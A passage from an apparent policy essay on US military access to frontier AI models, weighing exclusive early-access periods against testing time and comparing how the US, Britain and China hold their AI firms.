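The formula assumes that the rival can use its copy at once, which overstates how quickly the rival would benefit. Even so, a month's head start achieves little if security certification takes a year. Cutting the Pentagon's own delay from twelve months to two would save ten times as much time as the head start provides. Elbaum partly accepts this. He calls access to the best models necessary but not sufficient for a military advantage, and he also wants them adapted and tested faster.

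A longer exclusive period would help more but would have larger drawbacks. The company would lose sales, though a contract could compensate it, and a competitor might release an equally good model in the meantime. If the model could find software flaws, banks, hospitals and allies would have to wait to use it. Companies might also hesitate to let Pentagon staff watch their research after seeing how the department treated Anthropic, and contracts could not easily make up for that loss of trust.

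Thirty days of early access is easier to justify as time for testing. Government specialists could look for dangerous abilities and unexpected refusals, and warn the organisations most at risk. Testing would address the appeals court's worry about Claude more directly than a ban does, but the Pentagon has too few testers to make full use of even thirty days.

### A state's hold over its firms

A supplier's refusal limits a state's access to technology, but the state's ability to respond depends mostly on its organisation, meaning how it turns the companies on its territory into a dependable source of technology. The United States already had the companies, and it got other suppliers quickly because its officials could negotiate with several at once. It lost in one court largely because its leaders announced the punishment on social media before completing the required steps and justified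 it with a four-page memorandum.

For an ally such as Britain, access to the same models matters most, because another country's companies and officials control the supply. Britain can improve its chances of access by building a good testing institute, but those companies and officials make the final decision.

Tighter government control over AI companies isn't always better organisation. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist intelligence work, and a Chinese developer could hardly expect to win a court case against the army. The Chinese government can therefore count on cooperation at home, but foreign customers have more reason to distrust Chinese suppliers. American courts let a company refuse government demands without being ruined, which may make people more willing to build AI companies in the United States. However, the Pentagon then has to keep more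 than one supplier or accept some of the companies' conditions.
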